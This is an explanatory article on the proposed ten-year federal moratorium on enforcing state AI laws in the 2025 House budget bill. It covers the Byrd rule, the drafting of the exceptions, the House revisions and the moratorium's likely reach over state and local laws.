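# The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's 2025 budget text: wording and scope

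## Why a budget bill carried a bar on state AI laws

Section 43201 was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that Republicans in the US House of Representatives wrote in May 2025. The section gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize computer systems with commercial artificial intelligence. Its subsection (c), the moratorium, barred states and their local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (software whose scores or recommendations materially influence or replace human decisions). The House passed a revised version of the moratorium on 22 May 2025, but the Senate rewrote it again and then voted 99–1 to remove it, so it never became law.

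The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the original wording (the "committee text") on Sunday 11 May and approved it three days later. A ban on enforcing state regulation is unusual in a budget bill, and Senate procedure explains most of why it was there.

### Reconciliation, the Byrd rule and preemption

Most contested bills need 60 votes in the Senate because ending debate takes three-fifths of senators. Reconciliation lets fiscal legislation avoid that requirement. The two chambers first adopt a budget resolution, which instructs named committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by set amounts. The committees draft changes to the laws they oversee, and the budget committees combine the drafts into a bill. Senate debate on that bill is limited to 20 hours, so the majority can reach a final vote without three-fifths support, as the Congressional Research Service explains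 in *The Reconciliation Process* (2026). The 2025 resolution instructed Energy and Commerce to find $880 billion in savings over ten years and left the choice of policies to the committee.

The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. Any senator may object that a provision is "extraneous" to the budget instructions. If the presiding officer agrees, on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill goes forward. Keeping the provision takes 60 votes, the threshold that reconciliation is used to avoid.

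The rule contains six tests, and two of them threatened section 43201. A provision fails if it neither changes spending or revenue nor sets a term or condition on which the government spends or collects money. It also fails if its budget effects are "merely incidental" to its non-budgetary parts. This second test can be strict. In 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), the parliamentarian advised that a reconciliation bill could not repeal the requirement that Americans carry health insurance. Repealing it along with the matching requirement for employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but she judged that the policy's effects far outweighed the savings.

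The Byrd rule applies only in the Senate, so a House committee can include a provision that may violate it in its part of the bill and leave the dispute for later. Doubts about the moratorium arose at once. On 12 May, *State AI Regulation Ban Tucked into Republican Tax, Fiscal Bill* (2025), in Claims Journal, described it as unlikely to meet the Senate's standard.

The moratorium's legal force would have come from preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and when a statute spells out which state laws must give way, lawyers call it express preemption. Congress often preempts state laws to replace many state standards with one national standard, but the original provision would have stopped enforcement of most state AI laws without supplying a federal replacement (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

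Commentators disagreed about whether the moratorium counted as preemption. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued in *Policy analysis* that preemption requires the federal government to commit to policies of its own in the area it takes over. On that view, a moratorium looked like a fallback. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called it express preemption. Their *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which removed state barriers to entry without, they argued, putting a new regulatory regime in their place. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Federal Communications Commission already regulated telephone companies, while no federal agency had comparable authority over AI.

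### What the states had begun to regulate

Congress had passed no general statute on AI by the spring of 2025. Federal agencies and courts applied older laws on discrimination, deception and product safety to AI, and state legislatures addressed what those laws did not cover. Thierer (2025) reports in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* that more than 900 AI-related bills had appeared across the country by the end of March, compared with 743 in all of 2024. By early May the count had passed 1,000.

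These figures measure legislators' interest in AI better than they measure regulation, because most bills fail and the total includes proposals that would only study or promote AI. In *1,000 AI Bills*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) themselves praised several state measures, including a Montana law of April 2025 that protects access to computing resources and a Utah office that offers AI companies "regulatory mitigation" while they work out safeguards with the state.

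They objected to two other kinds of measure. The first would have put safety duties on the developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable systems. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts were considering their own. The second targeted discrimination by automated systems, and Colorado had already enacted a law of this kind. California also had a statute, due to take effect in 2026, that required developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data. Government Technology cited it as an example of a law the moratorium would make unenforceable. The moratorium would therefore have affected a small number of enacted laws and a very large number of proposals.

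### The "learning period" and the internet tax precedent

Thierer first proposed a "learning period" moratorium in May 2024 and urged it on Congress's Joint Economic Committee a month later (Thierer, 2024). On 3 April 2025 he proposed it to the Energy and Commerce Committee in comments to its working group on data privacy. He would have preferred Congress to preempt state AI rules comprehensively, but he thought the scope of preemption would be hard to define and doubted that members could agree on a national framework. He argued that a pause on new rules would give developers, especially small ones, room to experiment and give lawmakers time to learn which problems deserved regulation.

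On 8 May Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four technology executives whether they would support a "10-year learning period" that kept states from setting comprehensive AI rules, or some other form of federal preemption. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach sounded great to him, according to the transcript of the committee's *Winning the AI Race* hearing (2025). Frazier and Thierer's article in *Lawfare*, a law and national security publication, came out on 9 May, and the House committee's text followed on 11 May. Zweifel-Keegan concluded that lawmakers in the two chambers had coordinated. The dates are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish who drafted the language.

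The committee's text was harsher on the states than R Street had requested. Thierer proposed pausing new federal and state AI mandates while leaving older laws in force, though he somewhat inconsistently listed Colorado's 2024 law among the targets. His comments did not say how long the pause should last. The committee's ten-year moratorium covered "any law or regulation" of the relevant kind, whatever its date, and did not restrict federal agencies.

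Supporters' favorite precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. Cruz told his hearing that Congress had enacted a "10-year Internet tax moratorium" that year, but the original term was three years, from October 1998 to October 2001. Congress extended it eight times and then made the ban on taxing internet access permanent in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016). One can read that record as evidence that the policy worked, or as a warning that temporary bans on state action tend to outlast their original terms.

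The 1998 act was also much narrower than the committee text. It stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access, and from taxing electronic commerce twice or more heavily than ordinary commerce. A state could still charge sales tax on a book bought online if the rate was the same as in a shop. A grandfather clause let thirteen states keep their existing taxes on internet access, and the act set up a commission to study the subject. The committee text had neither provision, but its exception for general laws that treat AI and comparable technology alike drew partly on the act's idea of equal treatment.

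The constitutional arguments for the two measures also differed. Both rest on Congress's power over interstate commerce. Zweifel-Keegan observed that a tax on an online sale is so closely tied to that commerce that the power is hard to contest, but he thought the tie between interstate commerce and a state's rules on the development of AI systems was "almost certainly more attenuated". He expected lawsuits if the moratorium passed. Although the two measures share a name, the tax act is weak support for a ten-year halt to regulation, because few people doubted that Congress could do what the act shows it can, which is suspend one kind of state levy on a new industry.

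### The $500 million

Subsection (a) of section 43201 appropriated $500 million to the Department of Commerce for fiscal year 2025, available until 30 September 2035. The stated purpose was "to modernize and secure Federal information technology systems" by deploying commercial AI and automation and by replacing antiquated business systems. Subsection (b) then listed what the Secretary of Commerce had to spend it on:

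- replacing or modernizing old business systems with commercial AI systems and automated decision systems;
- helping the department adopt AI models that make its operations and services more efficient;
- improving the cybersecurity of federal information technology systems, through modernized architecture, automated threat detection and integrated AI tools.

The purpose clause in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) refers to federal systems in general, but each of the three authorized uses contains the words "within the Department of Commerce", which limits the money to that department. Government Executive's *Reconciliation text includes $500 million for modernization and AI at Commerce* (2025) describes the sum as funding for federal IT modernization, then explains in the next paragraph that Commerce would use it on its own systems. The difference in scope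 matters for the argument that linked the money to the moratorium.

A bare prohibition on state enforcement would be vulnerable under the Byrd rule because it neither spends nor raises money. Placed beside an appropriation, it can at least be presented as part of a spending program, and Zweifel-Keegan thought the placement was deliberate. The drafting gives that presentation some support. The money was for buying AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, the same three categories that the moratorium shielded from state law, and both provisions used the same definitions. Their periods also nearly matched. If the section had taken effect in the summer of 2025, the moratorium would have expired within months of the deadline for committing the funds.

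Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute whose funders include corporations, made the fullest case for a real connection. In *Fragmented AI Laws Will Slow Federal IT Modernization in the US*, Castro (2025) argued that federal agencies depend on what the private market offers because they have legal instructions to prefer commercial products to custom-built software. AI systems cost a great deal to develop but little to supply to each additional customer, so developers need a large market to spread the expense. If conflicting state rules push a developer out of some states, or force it to build for the strictest, the cost per user rises and the government gets more expensive and worse tools. Castro therefore called the moratorium "an essential element" of the modernization plan.

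Castro's argument is economically plausible, though he put no figure on the effect. But it doesn't fully support section 43201, because the $500 million could not have paid for any of his examples, which were cancer detection at the Department of Veterans Affairs, facial recognition at Homeland Security, and the needs of the Defense and Energy departments.

Zweifel-Keegan predicted that critics would see the link as contrived. The National Conference of State Legislatures objected that the moratorium would mainly limit state authority and would not directly change federal spending or revenue. Frazier and Thierer recorded supporters' reply that a uniform national market would bring growth, which would in turn bring tax receipts. But the "merely incidental" test exists to discount that sort of indirect gain, and it is hard to see how half a billion dollars of computer purchases could outweigh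 a ten-year suspension of state law when $147 billion had not been enough in 2015.

Nothing in subsections (a) and (b), which provided the money, depended on the moratorium in subsection (c). Commerce would have received its money even if states kept enforcing their AI laws, and the moratorium would have applied even if Commerce spent nothing. Under the parliamentarian's past advice, a term or condition is something necessary to how money is spent or collected. The Congressional Research Service suggests checking this by removing the words and seeing whether the cost estimate changes. Without the moratorium, the appropriation would still have been $500 million. Placing the moratorium in the same section as the appropriation also gave it little protection, because a senator can raise a Byrd rule objection to particular lines without challenging the rest of the section.

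### The committee vote

The Energy and Commerce Committee began considering its portion of the budget bill on the afternoon of 13 May, in four parts covering energy, the environment, communications and health. Section 43201 was in the communications part, Subtitle C, directly after a plan to auction radio spectrum, and members reached it in the small hours of 14 May.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the defense of the moratorium. He repeated the procurement argument, and Axios reported that he also said the moratorium would protect small entrepreneurs who could not afford to comply with differing state rules. He told colleagues that Congress needed to "get its act together" and pass a federal framework, and that "no one wants this to go on for ten years". But the committee text had no clause that would end the moratorium early if Congress passed a framework, and none that required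 Congress to pass one. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, replied that her state had passed laws against harms for which there was no clear federal protection.

*US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that an attempt to remove the moratorium failed. Democrats offered three amendments to Subtitle C, the last from Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Each failed 24–29, according to the official record in the committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025). The committee then approved the subtitle 29–24 without changing section 43201.

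## What the text said, and how the House revised it

Subsection (c) of section 43201 contained the bar on enforcement and its exceptions, and subsection (d) contained the definitions. Together they fill about three pages of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Title IV—Energy and Commerce, Subtitle C—Communications* (2025). The drafters left little else to show what they meant, so readers have to infer the meaning of the moratorium's doubtful parts from its wording. The majority staff's memo to committee members, *Full Committee Markup on May 13, 2025* (2025), restated the bar without giving a reason for it and did not mention the exceptions.

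### The bar on enforcement

Paragraph (c)(1) applied to every state and "political subdivision" of a state, which means counties, cities and other local governments. The moratorium covered any law or regulation "regulating" one of the three technologies and was to last ten years from the date of enactment.

The bar applied only to enforcement, so legislatures could still have passed AI bills and governors could have signed them. States could not have enforced those laws until the moratorium ended, and a state could have written one in 2030 to take effect in 2035. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described a moratorium that would "nullify or prevent" state AI laws. That overstates the legal effect, since nothing in the section repealed a state law or stopped a state from enacting one. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, from Maria Cantwell,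 the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, more accurately called it an "enforcement moratorium". The practical difference is smaller than the legal one, because few legislators would spend a session on a law that nobody could enforce for a decade.

The section did not address private lawsuits. A consumer who sues an AI company under a state statute is neither a state nor a political subdivision, so on a literal reading the consumer could have sued even where the state attorney general could not. The company would have answered that a court is part of the state, and that a judge who awards damages under a state AI law is enforcing it. One of the exceptions gives this answer some support, because it lists "civil liability" among the requirements that a state could not impose specially on AI. That suggests the drafters meant to stop damages as well as fines. But federal courts,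 which are not part of any state, also hear claims under state law. The company's argument could therefore have had the odd result that the same claim failed in state court and succeeded in federal court.

The committee text left unclear whether a state could sue after the moratorium ended over something a company did while it was in force. The words "during the 10-year period" came near the end of a long sentence and could attach either to "enforce" or to "regulating". If they limited "enforce", which is the more natural reading, a state could sue in 2036 over a violation of its AI law in 2030, provided that its own deadline for bringing the case had not passed. If they limited "regulating", the state could never act on anything a company did in those ten years. The section had no clause on old conduct to settle the question. It also had no exception for cases already under way, so a state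 that had sued before enactment would apparently have had to stop.

### The four definitions

The committee text took its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That definition roughly covers a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. An "artificial intelligence model" is a software component that uses AI to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs. The term "artificial intelligence system" is much broader. In the committee text, it covered any data system, software, hardware, application, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. A car that steers itself back into its lane would qualify, as would a phone whose keyboard predicts the next word.

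The definition of "automated decision system" did not require AI at all. It covered any computational process that meets three conditions:

- it derives from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI;
- it produces a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation;
- it does so to "materially influence or replace" human decisions.

The definition is broad enough to cover a simple credit score. Suppose a lender examines 10,000 old loans and uses regression, a standard statistical technique, to estimate which facts about the borrowers went with repayment. The lender turns the results into a points table that adds points for each year without a missed payment and deducts them for each credit card near its limit. A short program totals a new applicant's points, and the lender refuses anyone below 600. Lenders used such scores long before anyone called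 them AI, but the program is a computational process, the points come from statistical modeling, and a score is the definition's first example of a simplified output. In this case, the score alone determines the decision. If a loan officer weighed it along with the rest of the file, it would probably still "materially influence" the outcome, though the bill did not define "materially".

So the credit score falls within the definition, as would a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants by weights drawn from past hires. A fixed income limit for a public benefit probably does not, because legislators chose it rather than deriving it from data.

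The moratorium covered a state law only if the law was one "regulating" a technology that met the text's definitions. "Regulating" may cover only laws aimed at AI or automated decisions, such as a statute on how companies build credit scores. Or it may cover any law that governs what people do with such systems, including a fair-lending statute that applies whether a person or a program rejects the applicant. Under the wider reading, with definitions this broad, the moratorium reached much ordinary commercial law, which would survive only if an exception applied.

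### Exceptions (A) to (D)

The exceptions were in paragraph (c)(2), the rule of construction. It preserved the enforcement of "any law or regulation that" met four conditions:

- (A) its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to make AI easier to deploy or operate;
- (B) its primary purpose and effect is to streamline procedures such as licensing, permits, zoning and procurement in a way that helps people adopt AI;
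- (C) it puts no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability, tax or anything else), unless federal law imposes the requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on comparable systems that do not use AI;
- (D) it charges no fee and requires no bond, unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs and treats AI like comparable systems.

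Conditions (A) to (C) are shortened here to mention only AI, but each also covered automated decision systems. The drafters joined the list with "and", and the moratorium's scope depends largely on what they meant by it. Two hypothetical laws show why. One is a general consumer-fraud statute that forbids sellers to deceive customers, with or without AI. The other is an AI-specific law that requires developers to test their models and publish the results, but charges them no fee.

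| | General consumer-fraud statute | AI-specific testing law with no fee |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Helps AI | Fails | Fails |
| (B) Streamlines procedures | Fails | Fails |
| (C) No special requirement on AI | Meets | Fails |
| (D) No improper fee | Meets | Meets |
| **If a law must meet all four** | Not protected | Not protected |
| **If any one is enough** | Protected | Protected |
| **If a law needs (A), or (B), or both (C) and (D)** | Protected | Not protected |

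Requiring a law to meet all four conditions fits the ordinary sense of "and" and the singular phrase "any law", which suggests one law with several features. But under this reading the exceptions would not protect the fraud statute, so the state would have to argue that a general ban on deception does not "regulate" AI. This reading also makes part of (C) nearly useless. If every protected law also had to have the promotion of AI as its primary purpose, the clause on generally applicable laws would hardly ever matter. Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave words without effect.

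But "and" can also join separate categories. A museum that admits children, students and pensioners free doesn't require anyone to be all three. On that reading, the list exempts both the fraud statute, under (C), and the testing law, because a law that charges no fee automatically satisfies (D). The moratorium would then have blocked little except AI laws with improper fees, and Congress would have had no reason to write a ten-year bar that narrow.

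Most commentators settled on a reading between these two, in which the exceptions protect laws that help AI and also laws that treat AI like other technology and charge it no special fees. On this reading, a law needs to meet (A), or (B), or both (C) and (D). Representative Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in committee, described its effect on general law in the same way at a hearing on 21 May. He said that states would be free to apply consumer protection laws on fraud and deception if those laws did not target AI, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The purpose that supporters gave for the moratorium is also consistent with this reading. Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, called it necessary to resolve a patchwork of state regulation, as The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) reported,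 and people do not usually count old fraud statutes as part of a patchwork of AI rules.

This middle reading gives each condition an effect and produces a sensible result, but it is still an inference. To adopt it, a court would have had to treat the items as alternatives in one part of the list and as joint requirements in another, although nothing in the committee text set (A) and (B) apart from (C) and (D). A judge who keeps strictly to the words might have rejected this reading.

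Even on the middle reading, (C) is harder to satisfy than Obernolte's account implies, because the bill did not define "generally applicable law". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI later found that experts agree very little about what the phrase means in proposals of this kind. He thought the only certain point was that it describes a law that does not single out AI.

A law that passed this test also had to treat AI in the same manner as "models and systems" that provide comparable functions without being AI or automated decision systems. If a state applied a ban on hiring discrimination to software that scores résumés, the obvious comparison would be with a human recruiter, but a recruiter is not a model or a system. Most other software that scores people counts as an automated decision system under the bill's definition, so it cannot serve as the comparison either. A state could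 reply that the ban treats everyone alike, which is surely what the drafters had in mind, but the broad definition left so few systems to compare that an employer would have had an argument against the ban.

### The House-passed text

The committee's wording went into the combined budget bill, which the House Budget Committee voted down on 16 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. The Budget Committee then approved the bill, and the revised wording of the moratorium appeared in the version that the House Rules Committee took up on 21 May. The Rules Committee voted eight to four against letting the House consider an amendment from Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, that would have removed the moratorium. It sent the bill to the floor under a rule that allowed no further amendments. The House passed the bill on 22 May by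 215 votes to 214, without a separate vote on the moratorium.

The House revision kept the core of the moratorium but changed almost every part of the section. Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* nevertheless described the measure as largely unchanged, and the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* still quoted the committee wording. The changes appear on pages 95 and 96 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comparative Print*, a computer-generated comparison that carries a warning against relying on it as authoritative. Another insertion appears only in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1*, the engrossed bill, which is the official copy of what the House passed.

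| Subject | Committee text | House-passed text |
|---|---|---|
| What a barred law does | "regulating" AI | "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI |
| Whose law it is | Any law or regulation | Any law or regulation "of that State or a political subdivision thereof" |
| Technology covered | No reference to commerce | Models and systems "entered into interstate commerce" |
| Ten-year period | Near the end of the sentence | Directly after "enforce" |
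| Laws that help AI or streamline procedures | Separate conditions, (A) and (B) | One condition with "or" inside it, joined to the other conditions by "and" |
| Criminal law | No exception | Exception for provisions that carry a criminal penalty |
| "Artificial intelligence system" | Includes "software" and "application" | Omits both words |
| Funds for Commerce | Available to 30 September 2035 | Available to 30 September 2034 |

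A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed consultation with consumer protection groups. The spokesperson said they were important for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material and for making sure that the moratorium did not weaken criminal penalties for abuses of AI. These reasons explain the criminal exception but not the rest of the revision.

The criminal exception preserved any provision "to the extent that" its violation carries a criminal penalty. A state could therefore have kept prosecuting people who use AI to make sexual images of children. The wording is less clear about provisions with both criminal and civil penalties. "To the extent that" may mean that the state could prosecute but not collect a civil fine, or that the whole provision survived. The exception set no minimum penalty and applied to laws on any subject, so a legislature could apparently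 have preserved an AI testing requirement by making a breach a minor offense. This would have encouraged states to use criminal law where a civil fine would do. The first Senate version dropped the exception, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in June (ARI, 2025).

The reference to interstate commerce tied the moratorium more closely to the constitutional power behind it, the point on which Zweifel-Keegan had expected lawsuits. But the bill did not explain when a system has "entered into" that commerce. A chatbot sold nationwide plainly has, but a model that a hospital trains and runs for its own patients may not have, and neither may a frontier model that its developer has not yet released. A state that required safety tests before release could have argued that the moratorium did not yet apply. The developer would have replied that the chips, data and investment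 behind the model had crossed state lines, although the bill required the model itself to enter commerce.

The words "of that State or a political subdivision thereof" came from a late package of amendments by Jodey Arrington of Texas, who chaired the Budget Committee. The House Rules Committee's *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R.1) to Provide for Reconciliation* (2025) summarizes the package as "technical and conforming changes", but this insertion changed which laws states could enforce. It was easy to miss, and the law firm DLA Piper quoted the revised bar without it. Some federal statutes, including the 1998 law on children's online privacy, allow state attorneys general to sue companies that break them. The committee text barred states from enforcing "any law" that regulates AI, which could include federal law, and relied on condition (C) to protect these suits. The insertion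 limited the bar to a state's own laws and those of its local governments, so state officials could clearly have gone on enforcing federal ones.

Moving the ten-year period next to "enforce" made clear that the period limited enforcement, and made it very hard to argue that the text gave permanent amnesty for conduct during the moratorium. In 2036, a state would have had a good argument for pursuing conduct from 2030, although a company could still have argued that it had relied on the moratorium. The revision did not address private lawsuits. Section 43201 also did not define "State", though the same bill's Medicaid work requirement defines the word to include the District of Columbia, so it remained unclear whether the moratorium applied to the District and the territories.

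Other changes probably mattered less. Removing "software" and "application" from the definition of an AI system narrowed the wording, but most programs would still count as a "tool" or "utility", and the definition of an AI model still covered software components. The earlier deadline for the Commerce money matched the end of the ten-year period covered by the committee's budget instructions, fiscal years 2025 to 2034. A moratorium beginning in the summer of 2025 would therefore have continued for most of a year after that deadline.

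The new phrase "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" looks like an attempt to confine the bar to laws that constrain AI. A law that only funds or permits AI would then have fallen outside the bar without needing an exception. The phrase helps the states less with general laws, because a fraud statute, for example, also limits what a company may do with a chatbot.

The fraud statute also depended on the rearranged exceptions. The House put "or" between laws that help AI and laws that streamline procedures, making clear that a law did not have to do both. But it kept "and" between that condition and the conditions on substantive requirements and fees. This "and" is harder to excuse as loose drafting than the one in the committee text, because the drafters had just gone through the same list and changed one connection to "or". Taken literally, the House version protected a noncriminal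 law only if it helped AI or streamlined procedures, and also imposed no special requirement and charged no improper fee.

The AI-specific testing law could no longer easily avoid the moratorium on the ground that it charged nothing. The fraud statute was more vulnerable to preemption than before, because the middle reading was now harder to reconcile with drafting that looked deliberate. The state's best argument for the statute was still that the clause on generally applicable laws must have had some purpose. If a court rejected that argument, the state would have had to show that its ban on deception did not limit, restrict or regulate AI, or rely on any criminal penalties already in the statute.

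## Which state and local laws it would have reached

Four questions decide whether the House-passed text would have stopped a state from enforcing a particular law:

- Does the law limit, restrict or otherwise regulate an AI model, AI system or automated decision system that has entered interstate commerce?
- Does it single out that technology, or does it treat comparable systems in the same way?
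- If it does single AI out, is its purpose to make AI easier to deploy?
- Does breaking it carry a criminal penalty?

Which laws the moratorium would have reached also depends on how a court reads the exceptions. Many actual laws are easy to classify under the middle reading, which protects laws that help AI and laws that treat it like other technology.

### Laws written for AI

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the clearest example of a law the moratorium would have reached. It requires companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, with duties such as impact assessments and risk management policies. None of the moratorium's exceptions would have applied, because the act regulates AI by name, does nothing to speed its adoption and creates civil rather than criminal liability. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*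 (Haykel, 2025), a survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists it among the laws the moratorium would "likely" void. Governor Jared Polis, who signed the act, supported the moratorium. A spokesman quoted by IAPP said Polis wanted Congress to have a chance to create "a true 50-state solution". Most of the act's duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026, but the legislature later postponed that date.

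Colorado would have kept its ordinary civil rights laws, but not the duty to look for discrimination before it happened. In August 2024, Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to stop employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and to make them tell workers when they use it. Haykel expected the moratorium to block this amendment. But the Act's older ban on employment discrimination does not mention AI, so Illinois could have continued applying it to an employer whose software rejected applicants because of their race.

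California's law on documenting training data, which covers details such as copyright status and any use of synthetic data, would very likely have become unenforceable too. The moratorium's exceptions include "documentation" among the requirements that a state could not impose specifically on AI, which implies that the drafters regarded a duty to document data as regulation. The state could have argued that such a duty places no limit on the model.

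The moratorium would also have covered future laws. Later in 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires major developers to explain how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks from their most advanced models (Insurance Journal, *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, 2025). In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) thought a court would probably not treat SB 53 as generally applicable, because it puts new duties specifically on AI companies.

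Cities had also written such rules. New York City requires bias audits of software that employers use to screen job candidates. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York raised the city's AI bias law at a June hearing, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025). San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis ban the use of algorithms to set rents, according to Cantwell. All of these measures apply specifically to covered systems. Without them, a city worried about landlords colluding through software would have had to rely on antitrust law, which applies whether or not landlords use software to fix rents.

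### Privacy, social media and deepfakes

The moratorium would have blocked parts of state privacy laws. The Texas statute lets residents see, correct and delete the data companies hold about them. It also lets them opt out of "profiling", meaning solely automated processing that evaluates a person, when a company uses the results for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A Texan could still have made a retailer delete an old address, but the state might have been unable to act against a company that ignored a request to opt out of profiling.

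Cantwell lists 17 states with such an opt-out and expected the moratorium to block those provisions but leave the rest of each privacy law in force. Haykel considered it only "possible" that the moratorium would block the Texas law, because a court might apply the moratorium only to laws mainly about AI, though he thought that reading conflicted with the plain words. The exception for generally applicable laws would have done little to protect the Texas law, because the definition of an automated decision system was so broad that it left few other systems for comparison.

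The same definition could have covered state social media laws. New York restricts algorithmic feeds that it considers addictive for minors unless a parent consents, and these feeds depend on programs that recommend posts. Haykel rated it "possible" that the moratorium would have reached this law and similar ones in Connecticut and Utah, but said none of them appeared to be an intended target.

Whether a state could enforce a deepfake law would often have depended on whether the penalty was civil or criminal. Arizona imposes a civil penalty on people who circulate a deceptive deepfake of a candidate within 90 days of an election without disclosing that AI generated it. Cantwell expected the moratorium to block that law, but a state that made the same conduct a crime could have kept prosecuting it. A 2025 Virginia law makes it a crime to use synthetic content for fraud or defamation and also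 lets the person shown sue for damages. The House-passed text would have protected the criminal provision but left the civil one at risk.

California Democrats objected in a letter that this difference would push states toward criminal penalties (Office of Rep. Matsui, *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues Opposing AI Moratorium Reconciliation Bill*).

### Biometric data, imitated voices and governments' own use

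Illinois's biometric privacy law of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar identifiers, and it lets people sue over violations. The law does not single out AI, and Jake Karr of New York University's law school counted it as generally applicable in Hendrix (2025), *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, a collection of comments by eight contributors. In the same collection, Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy thought the moratorium would reach laws on facial recognition.

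Illinois would have had the better argument, because its consent rule depends on what a company collects and not on the software it uses. The argument is weakest on the exception's requirement that a law treat AI in the same manner as systems with "comparable functions". Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports observed that AI often does things no earlier system could, and gave facial recognition as an example. A company that scans faces could therefore have argued that the exception did not apply because no comparable system existed. The company would also have had to show that the moratorium covered private lawsuits, which are how people enforce the Illinois law.

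Portland, Oregon, would have had more trouble defending its ordinance, which bars private businesses from using facial recognition in places of public accommodation, with exceptions such as access to a personal device. Unlike the Illinois law, the ordinance restricts a technology, and almost every use it forbids involves a covered system. A Maine law restricting facial surveillance by public officials raises a similar problem. Haykel thought a court might find that law generally applicable by treating facial recognition as a wider category than AI. But older face-matching software also produces a score or a classification. If that result influences a decision, the software is an automated decision system even without AI, so including it in the category does not make the law generally applicable.

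It is harder to tell whether the moratorium would have reached Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which became important in the Senate because of Marsha Blackburn. The act extends the state's protection of a person's name and likeness to the voice, including simulated voices. The advocacy group Public Citizen's *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium* describes the act as "voided". Bullock was less sure. The act forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means, although legislators obviously passed it because AI had made good copies possible. A judge might have called the act general because of its wording, or declined to because of its purpose.

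Haykel also noted that a court could examine either the 2024 amendment alone or the whole Tennessee statute on the commercial use of a person's identity. If it examined the whole statute, the state could argue that the amendment had only closed a loophole in an old law. Illinois could have made the same argument for its amendment to the Human Rights Act, but with less success, because that amendment explicitly mentions AI. The surveys did not mention that Tennessee also had some protection because the ELVIS Act changed the state's criminal code as well as its civil law. Under the House-passed text, prosecutors could have kept using any part of the act that carried a criminal penalty.

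Haykel and Cantwell disagreed most sharply about states' rules for their own use of AI. Maryland forbids its agencies to buy an AI system that lacks adequate safeguards. New Hampshire forbids its agencies to use AI to discriminate, or to conduct real-time biometric surveillance in public places without a warrant. Cantwell thought the moratorium would block laws on how states buy and use commercial AI, and gave both as examples. Haykel rated the New Hampshire law "unlikely" to be blocked, because it did not appear to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce.

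Cantwell and Haykel disagree partly because they worked from different versions of the text. Cantwell's summary describes the bar as the committee approved it, while Haykel relied on the words "entered into interstate commerce", which the House added later. But those words describe the AI system being regulated, not the state law. A program that New Hampshire buys from a company in another state has surely entered interstate commerce, so Cantwell's conclusion fits the House-passed text better than Haykel's, at least for commercial products. New Hampshire could still have argued that telling its own staff which software to use is not regulation, an argument courts often accept when a state acts as an ordinary customer.

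### What the surveys counted

Haykel's survey, dated 6 June 2025, covers 16 enacted laws in five policy areas. It is the more useful of the two main attempts to measure the moratorium's reach because it gives a reason for every rating.

| Policy area | Likely to fall | Possible | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection and algorithms | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Government use of AI | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Children's online safety | 0 | 3 | 0 |
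| Transparency and accountability | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harms from generative AI | 1 | 3 | 0 |

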